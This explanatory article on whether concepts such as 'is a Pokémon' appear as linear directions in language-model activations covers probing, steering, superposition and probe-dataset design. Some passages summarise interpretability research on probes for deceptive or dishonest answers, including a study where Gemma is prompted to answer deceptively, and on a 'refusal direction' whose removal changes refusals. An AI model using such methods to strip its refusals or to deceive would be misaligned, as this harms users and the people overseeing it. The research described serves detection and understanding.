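# Finding a Concept Such as "Is a Pokémon" as a Direction in a Language Model's Activations

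## What does it mean for a concept to be a direction?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. To make each prediction, it turns every piece of the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. Whatever the model has picked up about the text, such as that it is in French or that the last word names a Pokémon (a creature in the Japanese game franchise), has to be somewhere in those numbers. Interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such models, try to find out where. Much of their work rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent features as directions in activation space. The hypothesis has several versions, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as a family of claims.

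A feature, in that sentence, is a property of the input that the model itself represents, while a concept is a property that a person can name and label. "Is a Pokémon" is a concept, but whether it is also a feature of a particular model has to be tested, and nobody seems to have published a probing study of exactly this concept in a text model. The example of Pikachu, the best-known Pokémon, therefore uses invented numbers, and the evidence comes from concepts that researchers have studied.

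### From words to vectors

Before a language model processes the sentence "Ash chose Pikachu", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Tokenizers usually keep frequent words whole and split rare ones. This example assumes that the tokens are "Ash", "chose", "Pik" and "achu", though the split varies between tokenizers. An embedding table then gives each token a vector, which is an ordered list of numbers. The list has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. At this point "achu" has the same vector as in any other text.

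Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a running sum at each token position, called the residual stream. It is a vector that starts out as the token's embedding, and every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Attention blocks move information between positions, so at "achu" an attention block can bring in information from "Pik", or from "Ash" further back. It cannot bring in information from later positions, so the vector at "Ash" cannot reflect the Pikachu that comes after it.

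Attention blocks alternate with feed-forward blocks (also called MLPs), which work on one position at a time. Without its normalisation step, the formula that Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give for such a block is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{proj}}\,\sigma(W_{fc}\,h + b_{fc}) + b_{\text{proj}}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, the $W$s and $b$s are weights learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry of its input separately. An activation is any vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer, either in the stream or inside a block.

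After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector at "achu" into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Likely next tokens, perhaps a full stop, get high scores. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, and by the last layer it has become a prediction of the next one, so anyone looking for "is a Pokémon" has to look in the layers between.

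When a name is split into several tokens, the choice of which token's activations to examine also matters. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, found that models assemble a representation of the whole word at its last token, mainly in the early and middle layers. The last token draws heavily on the preceding tokens in layers 1 and 2 and draws little on them afterwards. For 85% of the words tested, a feed-forward block then added a vector that promoted the complete word. To test whether the last token's vector represented the whole word, the researchers copied it from Llama 2 7B, a Meta model, into a new prompt that told the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated the full word 64% of the time. For about 23% of the words, it failed with vectors from every layer.

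Names behave similarly. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) reports that at the last token of a multi-token word or named entity, information about the individual tokens disappears in the early layers. All this suggests reading "is a Pokémon" at "achu", a few layers in. It may also mean that some obscure Pokémon never get a whole-word representation, though that is a guess.

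### Scores, projections and probes

Three numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Let the activation at "achu" be $h = (2, 1, 3)$, and let the supposed Pokémon direction be $d = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$. A direction is a vector of length 1, and this one qualifies, since $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. To get the dot product of the two, multiply them entry by entry and add up:

$$0.6 \times 2 + 0 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$$

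That is Pikachu's score on $d$. If "Paris" has the activation $(2, -1, -0.5)$, its score is 0.8. When Pokémon names score high on $d$ and other words score low, $d$ represents the concept "is a Pokémon".

Geometrically, the score is how far the activation $h$ extends along $d$. Multiplying $d$ by the score gives the projection, $(2.16, 0, 2.88)$, which is the part of $h$ that lies along $d$. The remainder, $(-0.16, 1, 0.12)$, has a score of zero on $d$.

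Researchers use this split to change a model's activations while it runs. In ablation, they remove the part of an activation along a direction, leaving only the remainder, and see what the model can no longer do. (They also ablate single neurons by switching them off.) In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to change the output. For example, adding $2d$ to "Paris" gives $(3.2, -1, 1.1)$, which scores 2.8. They can then check whether the model writes about Paris as if it were a Pokémon.

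A linear probe is a weighted sum plus a threshold. It answers "Pokémon" whenever

$$w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n > t$$

and with $w = d$ and $t = 2$ it gets both Pikachu and Paris right. In practice the researcher runs labelled examples through the model, leaves the model's own weights alone, and fits $w$ and $t$ so that the answers match the labels as well as possible. Dividing $w$ by its length then gives a direction. The boundary between yes and no is flat, a plane perpendicular to $w$, and this limits what a probe can pick out. No linear probe can express "high on the first coordinate or on the second, but not on both".

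### Why look for a direction and not a neuron?

The direction $d$ mixes the first coordinate with the third. It would be simpler if one coordinate alone meant "Pokémon", and it is reasonable to hope for this in one part of the transformer, the feed-forward block. There, $\sigma$ acts on each coordinate separately, and researchers call these coordinates neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis, meaning that something in the architecture makes its axes special.

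The effect of the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, depends on the choice of axes. ReLU turns $(1, -1)$ into $(1, 0)$. But if we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes approximately $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. There is therefore some reason to expect training to line features up with the axes, and sometimes it apparently does. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to one property of the text, such as being Python code. Many other neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things.

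No function acts on the residual stream's coordinates one at a time. Every block takes its input through one matrix and adds its output through another, so rotating the stream, and all those matrices to match, leaves the model's output unchanged. Coordinate 417 now holds something else, but rotating $h$ and $d$ together does not change their dot product. So a direction in the stream can mean something even though there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to. A feed-forward neuron that fired on Pokémon names would also affect the stream along a direction, because each time it fired it would add a multiple of a fixed vector (its own column of $W_{\text{proj}}$), which can point anywhere.

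Trained models depart somewhat from the theory that no coordinate of the residual stream is special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, investigated reports that a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. In their own model of 200 million parameters, a typical layer had 20 to 60 such outliers out of 1,280 coordinates. The model's performance did not depend on them. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its performance, and models trained with randomly rotated streams did as well as the ordinary one. They mainly suspected Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, states outright that Adam is the cause. For someone looking for a Pokémon direction, the outliers are mostly a practical problem,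 because such large coordinates can dominate a dot product whatever the concept.

### More directions than dimensions

If features had to be perpendicular to each other, a stream with 1,000 coordinates could hold only 1,000 of them, too few even to give each species of Pokémon its own.

A model can get around this limit through superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. A small example has three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Let "is a Pokémon" be $(1, 0)$, "is a city" be $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and "is in French" be $(-0.5, -0.87)$. Any two of these have a dot product of −0.5. When only the Pokémon feature is present, with strength 1, the three scores are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, which leaves the correct reading. When the Pokémon and city features are both present at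 that strength, the activation is $(0.5, 0.87)$, and each of the two scores only 0.5. When all three are present, the vectors cancel and every score is 0. Superposition therefore works well only if the features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present, so they seldom occur together.

Elhage and colleagues saw small networks learn such arrangements. In *Toy Models*, they trained networks to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, a network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, a network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, a network kept all five, in a pentagon. For three equally important and equally rare features, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above. The researchers thought it very unclear how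 much of this carries over to real networks.

A high-dimensional space has room for far more features than a plane. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active at once, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to recover every feature by a dot product, up to a small error. Because of the logarithm, squaring the number of features only doubles this number of dimensions. The theorem does not show that training makes use of this room.

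If real models use superposition, a Pokémon direction will probably not line up with any single neuron, and scores on it will include a little interference from unrelated features. Researchers therefore train sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

### What a successful probe leaves open

Suppose a probe at the token "achu" separates Pokémon from everything else almost perfectly. The concept can then be read linearly from the activations, but the model may represent it along a different direction from the probe's, and it may not use the probe's direction for anything.

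A probe can read information from a model's activations fairly easily. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews studies in which probes trained on randomised versions of a model still recovered a significant amount of information. A good probe score therefore doesn't mean much without a baseline to compare it with.

The best probe for a concept may point in a different direction from the one the model uses to represent it. If activations are sums of features, each feature has a representation vector, which is what its presence adds to the activation. Garg and colleagues distinguish this from the feature's probe vector, whose dot product with the activation gives a reading of the feature. Suppose a Pokémon adds $(1, 0)$ and any talk of video games adds $(0.6, 0.8)$. Reading along $(1, 0)$ gives a text about PlayStation a Pokémon score of 0.6, when it should score 0. The vector $(1, -0.75)$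 gives Pokémon a 1 and video games a 0, so it separates them perfectly, but it lies 37 degrees away from what the model adds for Pokémon. It would be a poor vector for steering, because adding it to an activation adds Pokémon and also removes video games.

No probe score can show whether the model uses the direction. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) and *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) both make this point, and both intervene by changing or removing the direction to see whether the model behaves differently.

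Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while a prompt told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into latents (the entries of its dictionary). They ranked the latents by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only two latents were in the top 16 of both lists. Ablating latents that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many they ablated. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random ones flipped 1%.

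The gap is smaller in their robustness checks. When they ranked the latents on one half of the statements and ablated them on the other, ablating the shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers and ablating the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%. So the latents that the probe uses did affect the answers, but the probe's weights were a poor guide to which of them mattered most.

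## What does the linear representation hypothesis claim?

The idea that a direction can carry a meaning is older than today's language models. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) trained a neural language model and examined the vectors it learned for single words. The difference between the vectors for "apple" and "apples" was about the same as the difference between those for "car" and "cars", and other relations also had roughly constant offsets, so they could solve analogies by arithmetic. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they subtracted the vector for "man" from the vector for "king", added the vector for "woman", and found that the word whose vector was closest in direction to the result was "queen". The method correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions, such as "good is to better as rough is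 to what?", while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

Later word vectors did much better on the usual test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% on analogy questions. But *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced a larger and more balanced benchmark, with 99,200 questions about 40 relations. GloVe vectors that Gladkova and colleagues trained scored 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on the new one. Scores on the older test were inflated because more than half of its questions about meaning concerned countries and their capitals, a relation that word vectors capture unusually well.

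The relation closest to "is a Pokémon" in the new benchmark is "is a kind of", as in plum and fruit. A model that Gladkova and colleagues built from word counts answered at most 5% of those questions correctly, compared with up to 79% of the questions about capitals. The low score is weaker evidence against a Pokémon direction than it seems, because the analogy question requires the arithmetic to produce the word "fruit", whereas a Pokémon direction only has to separate Pokémon names from everything else.

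Elhage and colleagues made the general claim about neural networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. In a linear representation, as they define it, an activation is a sum

$$h = x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + x_3W_3 + \dots$$

where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly the feature is present. Only this sum has to be linear. Working out from a few tokens that a text is about a Pokémon can take any amount of nonlinear computation. The claim caught on quickly: Lee and colleagues counted two new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

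Whether a representation is linear also depends on how one defines the features. Lee and colleagues give the example of a small GPT model that Nanda and others trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes classified stones as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when classifying whether a stone belonged to the player about to move. A stone is black if it belongs to the player to move and that player is Black, or if neither is true. No linear probe can express this kind of either-or combination, so a linear probe for "black" can fail even when the model represents "mine" and "Black to move" linearly.

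### All features, or only some?

The claim that neural networks represent features as directions could be about all features or about some of them. Lee and colleagues credit Smith (2024) with distinguishing these as the strong and weak forms of the hypothesis.

One counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. The weak form has plenty of support, since sentiment, truthfulness, the latitude of places and many other features have turned out to be linear in some model. It is also nearly impossible to refute, because it claims only that some features are linear, and a nonlinear feature doesn't contradict that. For the same reason, we can't use the weak form to predict whether "is a Pokémon" is linear.

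Chris Olah, who had worked on *Toy Models*, came to find the original definition confusing for another reason. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal bulletin from the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that it conflated two claims: that every feature is one-dimensional, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares mainly about the second claim, which has two parts. Features combine by addition, so the activation for a French text about a Pokémon contains the French vector plus the Pokémon vector. Intensity works by scaling, so if a text is more strongly about Pokémon, the Pokémon vector gets longer but keeps the same direction.

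A feature can satisfy both conditions and still take up several dimensions. Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt to such features with little change, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if addition and scaling failed. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to know whether something "is a Pokémon", because any one fixed meaning inside a multidimensional feature still has its own direction.

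### Pairs, probes and steering

Researchers have meant different things by a linear representation of a concept. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found three meanings in the literature. The subspace meaning is that the vectors for pairs of words that differ only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, all differ along one line. The measurement meaning is that a linear probe can detect the concept from an activation. The intervention meaning is that adding some vector to the activation changes the concept in the model's output and leaves other concepts alone.

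They proved how these readings fit together at the very end of the model, where the final activation $h$ meets the unembedding matrix. That matrix holds a vector $\gamma(y)$ for every token $y$, and the probability that $y$ comes next is proportional to $\exp(h \cdot \gamma(y))$. Dividing one probability by another and taking the logarithm gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = h \cdot \big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big)$$

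Suppose every male–female pair differs by a positive multiple of one direction, $\gamma_F$. Then the right-hand side is a multiple of the activation's score on $\gamma_F$, so a direction that the word pairs share is also a linear probe for which of the two words the model is about to write.

Steering generally needs a different vector. Suppose we reuse the invented numbers from the video-game example, with $(1, 0)$ as the female direction and $(0.6, 0.8)$ as the French one. Adding $(1, 0)$ to the activation makes "queen" likelier than "king", but it also makes French words likelier. Adding $(1, -0.75)$ instead has the same effect on gender and none on language.

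Gender and language are what Park and colleagues call causally separable, meaning that either can vary while the other stays fixed, as in "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not causally separable, since a word that has become French cannot also become Russian. Their idea was to change how one measures angles, so that causally separable concepts always come out perpendicular. They call any inner product (a generalised dot product) with this property a causal inner product, and the one they use is

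$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, v$$

$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the whole vocabulary. It records how widely the vectors spread along each coordinate and which coordinates rise and fall together. Multiplying by its inverse cancels both effects, so a direction along which all words vary a lot counts for less. In the example, if words vary equally and independently in gender and language, and in nothing else, the covariance matrix is

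$$\begin{pmatrix}1.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

and its inverse times the female direction $(1, 0)$ is $(1, -0.75)$, precisely the steering vector that leaves French alone. So the same matrix that makes the two concepts perpendicular also turns a probe direction into a steering vector.

The ordinary dot product is an unreliable way to compare these directions. If we double the first coordinate of every unembedding vector and halve the first coordinate of every final activation, each product $h \cdot \gamma(y)$ and every prediction stay the same, so training gives no basis for choosing between the two versions. But the cosine of the angle between the female and French directions changes from 0.6 to 0.83. The causal inner product between them stays the same because the covariance matrix changes along with the vectors.

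The formula assumes that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, being French is uncorrelated with being female. Even under that assumption, a family of inner products qualifies, and Park and colleagues say they had no principle for picking this one.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference within a word pair lined up with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. Steering also worked. After "Long live the", the model's most likely next word was "king", but adding larger multiples of the female steering vector made "queen" the most likely and moved "king" out of the top five.

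The evidence about angles is weaker. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical replication, found perpendicular arrangements almost everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Lee and colleagues explain that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already nearly perpendicular, and that rescaling by the covariance can make vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts they represent are not causally separable.

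"Is a Pokémon" fits the framework badly. Pikachu has no counterpart that differs from it only in not being a Pokémon, the way a queen differs from a king only in gender. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the theory to categories without natural opposites, such as "is an animal". A more basic mismatch is that the concepts in these theorems are properties of the next word, whereas a probe at the token "achu" is supposed to detect what the model has just read. The female direction at the last layer indicates whether the model is about to write "queen", but not necessarily whether it has just read "queen".

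### A claim that could turn out false

Lee and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is too vague to be judged true or false without more detail. The success of the Othello probes depended on how the researchers defined the feature, and the success of the GloVe analogies depended on the questions used. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that any claim of linear representation should specify a model, a location in it, a feature and a dataset.

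It should also state whether it concerns formation or use. Formation means that the model has computed the feature in a form that a linear function can read. In their definition, this is so if there are weights $W$ and an offset $b$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathrm{loss}\big(W h(x) + b,\; y(x)\big)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

Here $h(x)$ is the activation for the input $x$, $y(x)$ is the correct label, and the average is over inputs drawn from the dataset's distribution $D$. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left-hand side is the probe's error rate, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error rate that still counts as success. Use means that a specified intervention on the representation changes the output in the way the concept implies.

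Written out for the running example, with invented details, a claim might look like this:

- Model: Llama 2 7B.
- Location: the residual stream after layer 6, at the last token of a name.
- Feature: 1 if the name belongs to a Pokémon species, 0 if it does not.
- Dataset: English sentences, half of them with Pokémon names and half with the names of other fictional creatures, real animals and Japanese brands.
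- Formation: some linear probe gets at most 5% of new sentences from this source wrong.
- Use: when a researcher removes the probe's direction at this layer, the model stops completing "Pikachu is a kind of" with "Pokémon", but it still completes "A poodle is a kind of" with "dog".

If the best linear probe gets 12% of examples wrong, the formation claim is false, and redefining "some" can't make it true. But the claim covers very little. It doesn't extend to layer 20, another model, or a dataset where the other half consists of Digimon, the creatures of a rival franchise.

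The definition of formation is also weaker than what Elhage and Olah meant, because it requires only that a linear probe can succeed. An activation could meet this requirement without being a sum of features, and without its Pokémon component growing longer as the text becomes more strongly about Pokémon. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, where a dot product recovers each feature.

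### When do two representations count as the same?

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Louie Hong Yao, Yuhao Li and Shengchao Liu, September 2026) argues that the versions of the hypothesis differ in which representations they treat as the same. In mathematics, a group action is a set of allowed changes, such as all rotations, together with a rule for how each change affects the objects under study.

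Their main example is the difference between an offset and a probe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that being a Pokémon adds $(1, 1)$ to an activation and that the best probe is also $(1, 1)$. We can describe the same model in other units by doubling the first coordinate of every activation and halving the weights that read it. The offset becomes $(2, 1)$ and the probe becomes $(0.5, 1)$. The probe still gives every activation the same score, but the two vectors are now 37 degrees apart. A computer stores both as lists of numbers, but the change of units affects them in opposite ways, so whether the probe points along the offset depends on the units.

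Some claims about a Pokémon direction depend more on the choice of coordinates than others. If a linear probe with a threshold can separate Pokémon from non-Pokémon, one can still do so after any invertible linear change of coordinates. The claim that the Pokémon direction is nearly perpendicular to the city direction remains true only under rotations and uniform rescaling. The effect of adding a vector of length 2 changes even under uniform rescaling.

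Researchers can slip from one kind of claim to another within a single study. Arditi and others found a vector connected with a model's refusal to answer requests. They added it to activations at full length, an intervention whose effect depends on the vector's length. They also removed the activations' component along the vector, which depends only on the line the vector lies on. Both interventions worked, and the researchers took both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao, Li and Liu do not dispute either result, but they want researchers to state the assumptions.

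This matters less to someone who studies one model in its given coordinates, because they can test directly whether an intervention changes the output. It matters more for comparisons between places in a model. Attention blocks, for example, compare positions by taking dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In the standard design, one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and a compensating one to the keys without changing the model's output. Doing so can change the cosine between two query vectors, so that cosine isn't meaningful by itself.

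### Why would a network represent features linearly?

Elhage and colleagues argued that linear representations are the natural format for a network made mostly of matrix multiplications. If "is a Pokémon" lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step by having weights along that direction. If it were stored nonlinearly, the network would need further layers to decode it. This seems right, but it is an argument about efficiency, and Lee and colleagues describe the idea that networks tend to use easily retrieved representations as largely speculative.

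In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in training instead. They assume that the values of a handful of yes-or-no concepts together determine the next token. A context such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles some of these concepts (royal) and leaves others open (male or female). The model learns one vector for each context and one for each token, and their dot products determine the next token's probabilities, as in Park's set-up.

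One of their theorems covers contexts that leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned that the odds of male against female are the same whatever the other concepts are. Then the log-odds of "king" against "queen" must equal the log-odds of "man" against "woman". The first is the dot product of the context's vector with $\gamma(\text{king}) - \gamma(\text{queen})$, and the second is its dot product with $\gamma(\text{man}) - \gamma(\text{woman})$. Since this holds for every such context, the two difference vectors are equal, and so the pairs are parallel, except in directions orthogonal to all of these contexts' vectors.

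The assumption fails in real language, since more kings than queens have ruled kingdoms. So Jiang and colleagues turned to contexts that determine gender, where the wrong word should have probability zero. The model's formula never gives exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the difference between the two words' vectors further in whatever direction lowers that probability. This amounts to training a classifier to separate male contexts from female ones. Mathematicians already knew that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then settles on the direction that leaves the widest margin between the two groups. The groups are the same for every male-female word pair, so the differences all end up pointing in the same direction.

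In simulations with three to seven concepts and randomly chosen dependencies between them, the differences for a given concept pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of at least 0.97. Jiang and colleagues then tested LLaMA-2 by comparing the difference between two contexts, such as the same sentence in French and in Spanish, with the corresponding difference between words. The two matched more closely than differences for two different concepts did, but far less closely than the differences in the simulations.

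The proofs rely on strong simplifications. Every combination of concepts has its own token, the gradient descent theorem covers only one part of the training problem, and the context vectors come from a lookup table instead of a transformer. Because the proofs don't use a transformer, they suggest that linearity comes from learning to predict tokens and does not depend on a particular architecture. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a theorem that also suggests this. Under certain conditions, if several models give identical output probabilities, a linear property holds in all of them or in none.

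Whether a model represents a relation linearly also seems to depend on how often the relation's members occur together in the training data. Lee and colleagues discuss experiments by Merullo and others on GPT-J and OLMo 7B, two openly available models. A linear function could take a subject's activation to its object's for frequent pairings, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and their chief executives. If the same holds for categories, Pikachu's activation may well lie along a Pokémon direction while some obscure species' does not. Nobody has shown that the frequency causes the linearity, though.

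### The price of linear reading

Cheap reading takes up space. Let a layer have $d$ dimensions and store $m$ features, at most $k$ of them active at once. If a later computation may use any method to recover them, on the order of $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough, a classical result from the field of compressed sensing. If it must recover each feature by a dot product, Garg and colleagues proved that no arrangement can do with fewer than about

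$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{m}{k}$$

dimensions, up to a constant factor. The $k^2\log m$ dimensions that they showed to be enough are therefore close to the minimum, and having many features active at once is unavoidably expensive.

Their proof of sufficiency is simple enough to put numbers in. Give every feature a random direction whose entries are all $+1/\sqrt{d}$ or $-1/\sqrt{d}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no two of these directions have a dot product larger than $\mu$ in size, provided that

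$$d = \frac{2}{\mu^2}\,(2\ln m - \ln\delta)$$

Suppose that each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), and that a reading above 0.5 counts as present. If at most five features are active, keeping each one's interference below 0.1 is enough, so $\mu = 0.1$. For a million features and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 6,400 dimensions. For a trillion features, it gives about 12,000. For a million features with ten active at once, $\mu$ must fall to 0.05, and the formula gives about 25,800 dimensions. For comparison, the residual stream of Llama 2 7B has 4,096 dimensions.

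These figures guarantee a correct reading even in the worst case, when all the interference from other active features pushes the same way. A real text surely has more than ten features, but much of their interference typically cancels. With random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 100 other features active, the interference on a given reading would usually be around $\sqrt{100/4096}$, or 0.16, well below the threshold of 0.5. So if occasional errors are acceptable, a model can store far more features than the guarantee allows.

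The bounds do not force unrelated features into nearly perpendicular directions. Garg and colleagues constructed an arrangement in which all the features' representation vectors point almost the same way, yet a dot product still recovers each feature. This works because each feature's probe vector is nearly perpendicular to the other features' representation vectors. The arrangement needs long vectors, however. If all the vectors have lengths close to 1, unrelated features do have separate, nearly perpendicular directions.

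### Proofs at the last layer, evidence in the middle

The theorems of Park and of Jiang start from the formula that turns the final activation into probabilities, so they apply only to the last layer before the unembedding. Park and colleagues state that they do not address intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues warn against the habit of citing such results to justify linear methods elsewhere in the model.

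Most of the experimental support for the hypothesis comes from middle layers. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collected, probing and steering for sentiment worked best in middle layers and got worse towards the end. Representations of time and place stopped improving about halfway through the model. One study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and three other behaviours found that probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of 28. But researchers found nonlinear representations most often in the last layers, where the theory predicts linearity.

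A concept may fade towards the end of the model because the residual stream ends up as a prediction of the next token, and a property of the current text may no longer be there to find. This would not explain why the concept is linear in the middle layers, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem. The capacity bounds do apply to those layers, but they show only that a linear arrangement has room for the features. The best reason to expect a model to adopt one at layer 6, where one might train a Pokémon probe, is still that linear features are easy for later layers to read, but nobody has turned this argument into a proof.

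## Which examples and checks does a Pokémon probe need?

Training a linear probe for "is a Pokémon" requires activations from Pokémon names and from other words. The positive examples are easy to collect from a list of the more than 1,000 species. The negative examples take more thought, because they determine which direction the probe finds.

Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the problem with the concept "is a politician". If every example is a person's name, labeled as a politician or not, the probe may find a direction for politics in general, which also responds to "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens instead, hardly any of them concern people, and the probe may find a direction for people of any kind. Either probe could still do well on test examples from its own dataset.

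### What each kind of negative rules out

Random words such as "window" and "Tuesday" differ from Pokémon names in many ways. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting creatures, or video games, or just names. Adding animals to the negatives closes off one of these shortcuts, because a probe that responds to every creature will now get the animals wrong. Other negatives close off others:

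| Negative examples | What the probe might detect without them |
|---|---|
| Animals ("otter", "salamander") | Creatures of any kind |
| Characters from other games ("Luigi", "Kirby") | Video-game characters |
| Digimon ("Agumon", "Gabumon") | Fictional monsters that people collect |
| Invented names ("Flamadillo") | Names that sound like a Pokémon's |
| Related words ("Poké Ball", "Ash") | Anything to do with the franchise |
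| Famous people and places ("LeBron James", "Paris") | Names that the model recognises |

Random words should stay in the dataset too. Without them, nothing in the training would keep the probe's score low on ordinary text.

Digimon are weaker negatives than they look because nearly all their names end in "-mon", and a tokenizer may well make that ending the last token. The probe could then reject every Digimon by its ending and still respond to monsters from a third franchise, so a few of those are worth including, such as Lamball from the game Palworld.

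Shared spelling can also make a probe respond to words that aren't about Pokémon. In *How Cute is Pikachu?*, Hämäläinen, Alnajjar and Partanen (2021) trained word vectors on 8,011 fan-written Pokémon stories. One of their methods, fastText, which builds a word's vector partly from its letter sequences, closely associated the fossil Pokémon Omanyte with "Oman" and "Omani", although neither word occurred in the stories. Different words can also share tokens in a language model. A probe might learn to treat "saur" as a sign of a Pokémon because of Bulbasaur, Ivysaur and Venusaur, and then respond to dinosaurs.

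Invented names test for this, but their correct label is unclear. A person who reads "Ash caught a wild Flamadillo" will conclude that Flamadillo is a Pokémon, and a good language model should too. So invented names belong in sentences without such hints. Even then, a high score could mean the model is making a sensible guess.

The kinds of negatives probably matter more than their number. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers, using either equal numbers of positives and negatives or many extra negatives. With one to ten positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC (the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative) of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was at most 0.007. A Pokémon dataset can have over 1,000 positives,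 so extra negatives would probably help little.

### Is it a Pokémon, or a name the model knows?

Pikachu is famous and Flamadillo doesn't exist, so a probe could tell real Pokémon from invented ones by detecting which names the model recognises. Models do seem to represent whether they recognise a name. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. They then used sparse autoencoders to split the activation at the last token of each name into latents, and looked for latents that were active on only one of the two groups.

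Ferrando and colleagues found latents that did this for all four types of name. One responded to unknown names, including an altered film title, "20 Angry Men", and a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers didn't test Pokémon, but latents that work for both cities and songs would probably work for Pokémon too.

To remove this confound, a researcher can compare Pokémon names that the model knows with other names that it knows. The researcher can ask the model about each creature's franchise, appearance and abilities, and keep only the names for which it answers correctly. Tyagi and Heimersheim similarly kept only emails that the model classified correctly when asked whether they were spam, because they wanted to test the probe and not the model's knowledge. For a Pokémon probe, the filter has to apply to the Digimon and other named negatives as well. If only the Pokémon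 had to pass it, the model would know all of the Pokémon but perhaps not all of the negatives, which would strengthen the confound.

After filtering, the results no longer cover obscure species. Filtering is also imperfect, since a model can guess correctly. Many Pokémon are Water types, for instance, so one correct answer about a species' type is weak evidence that the model knows the species.

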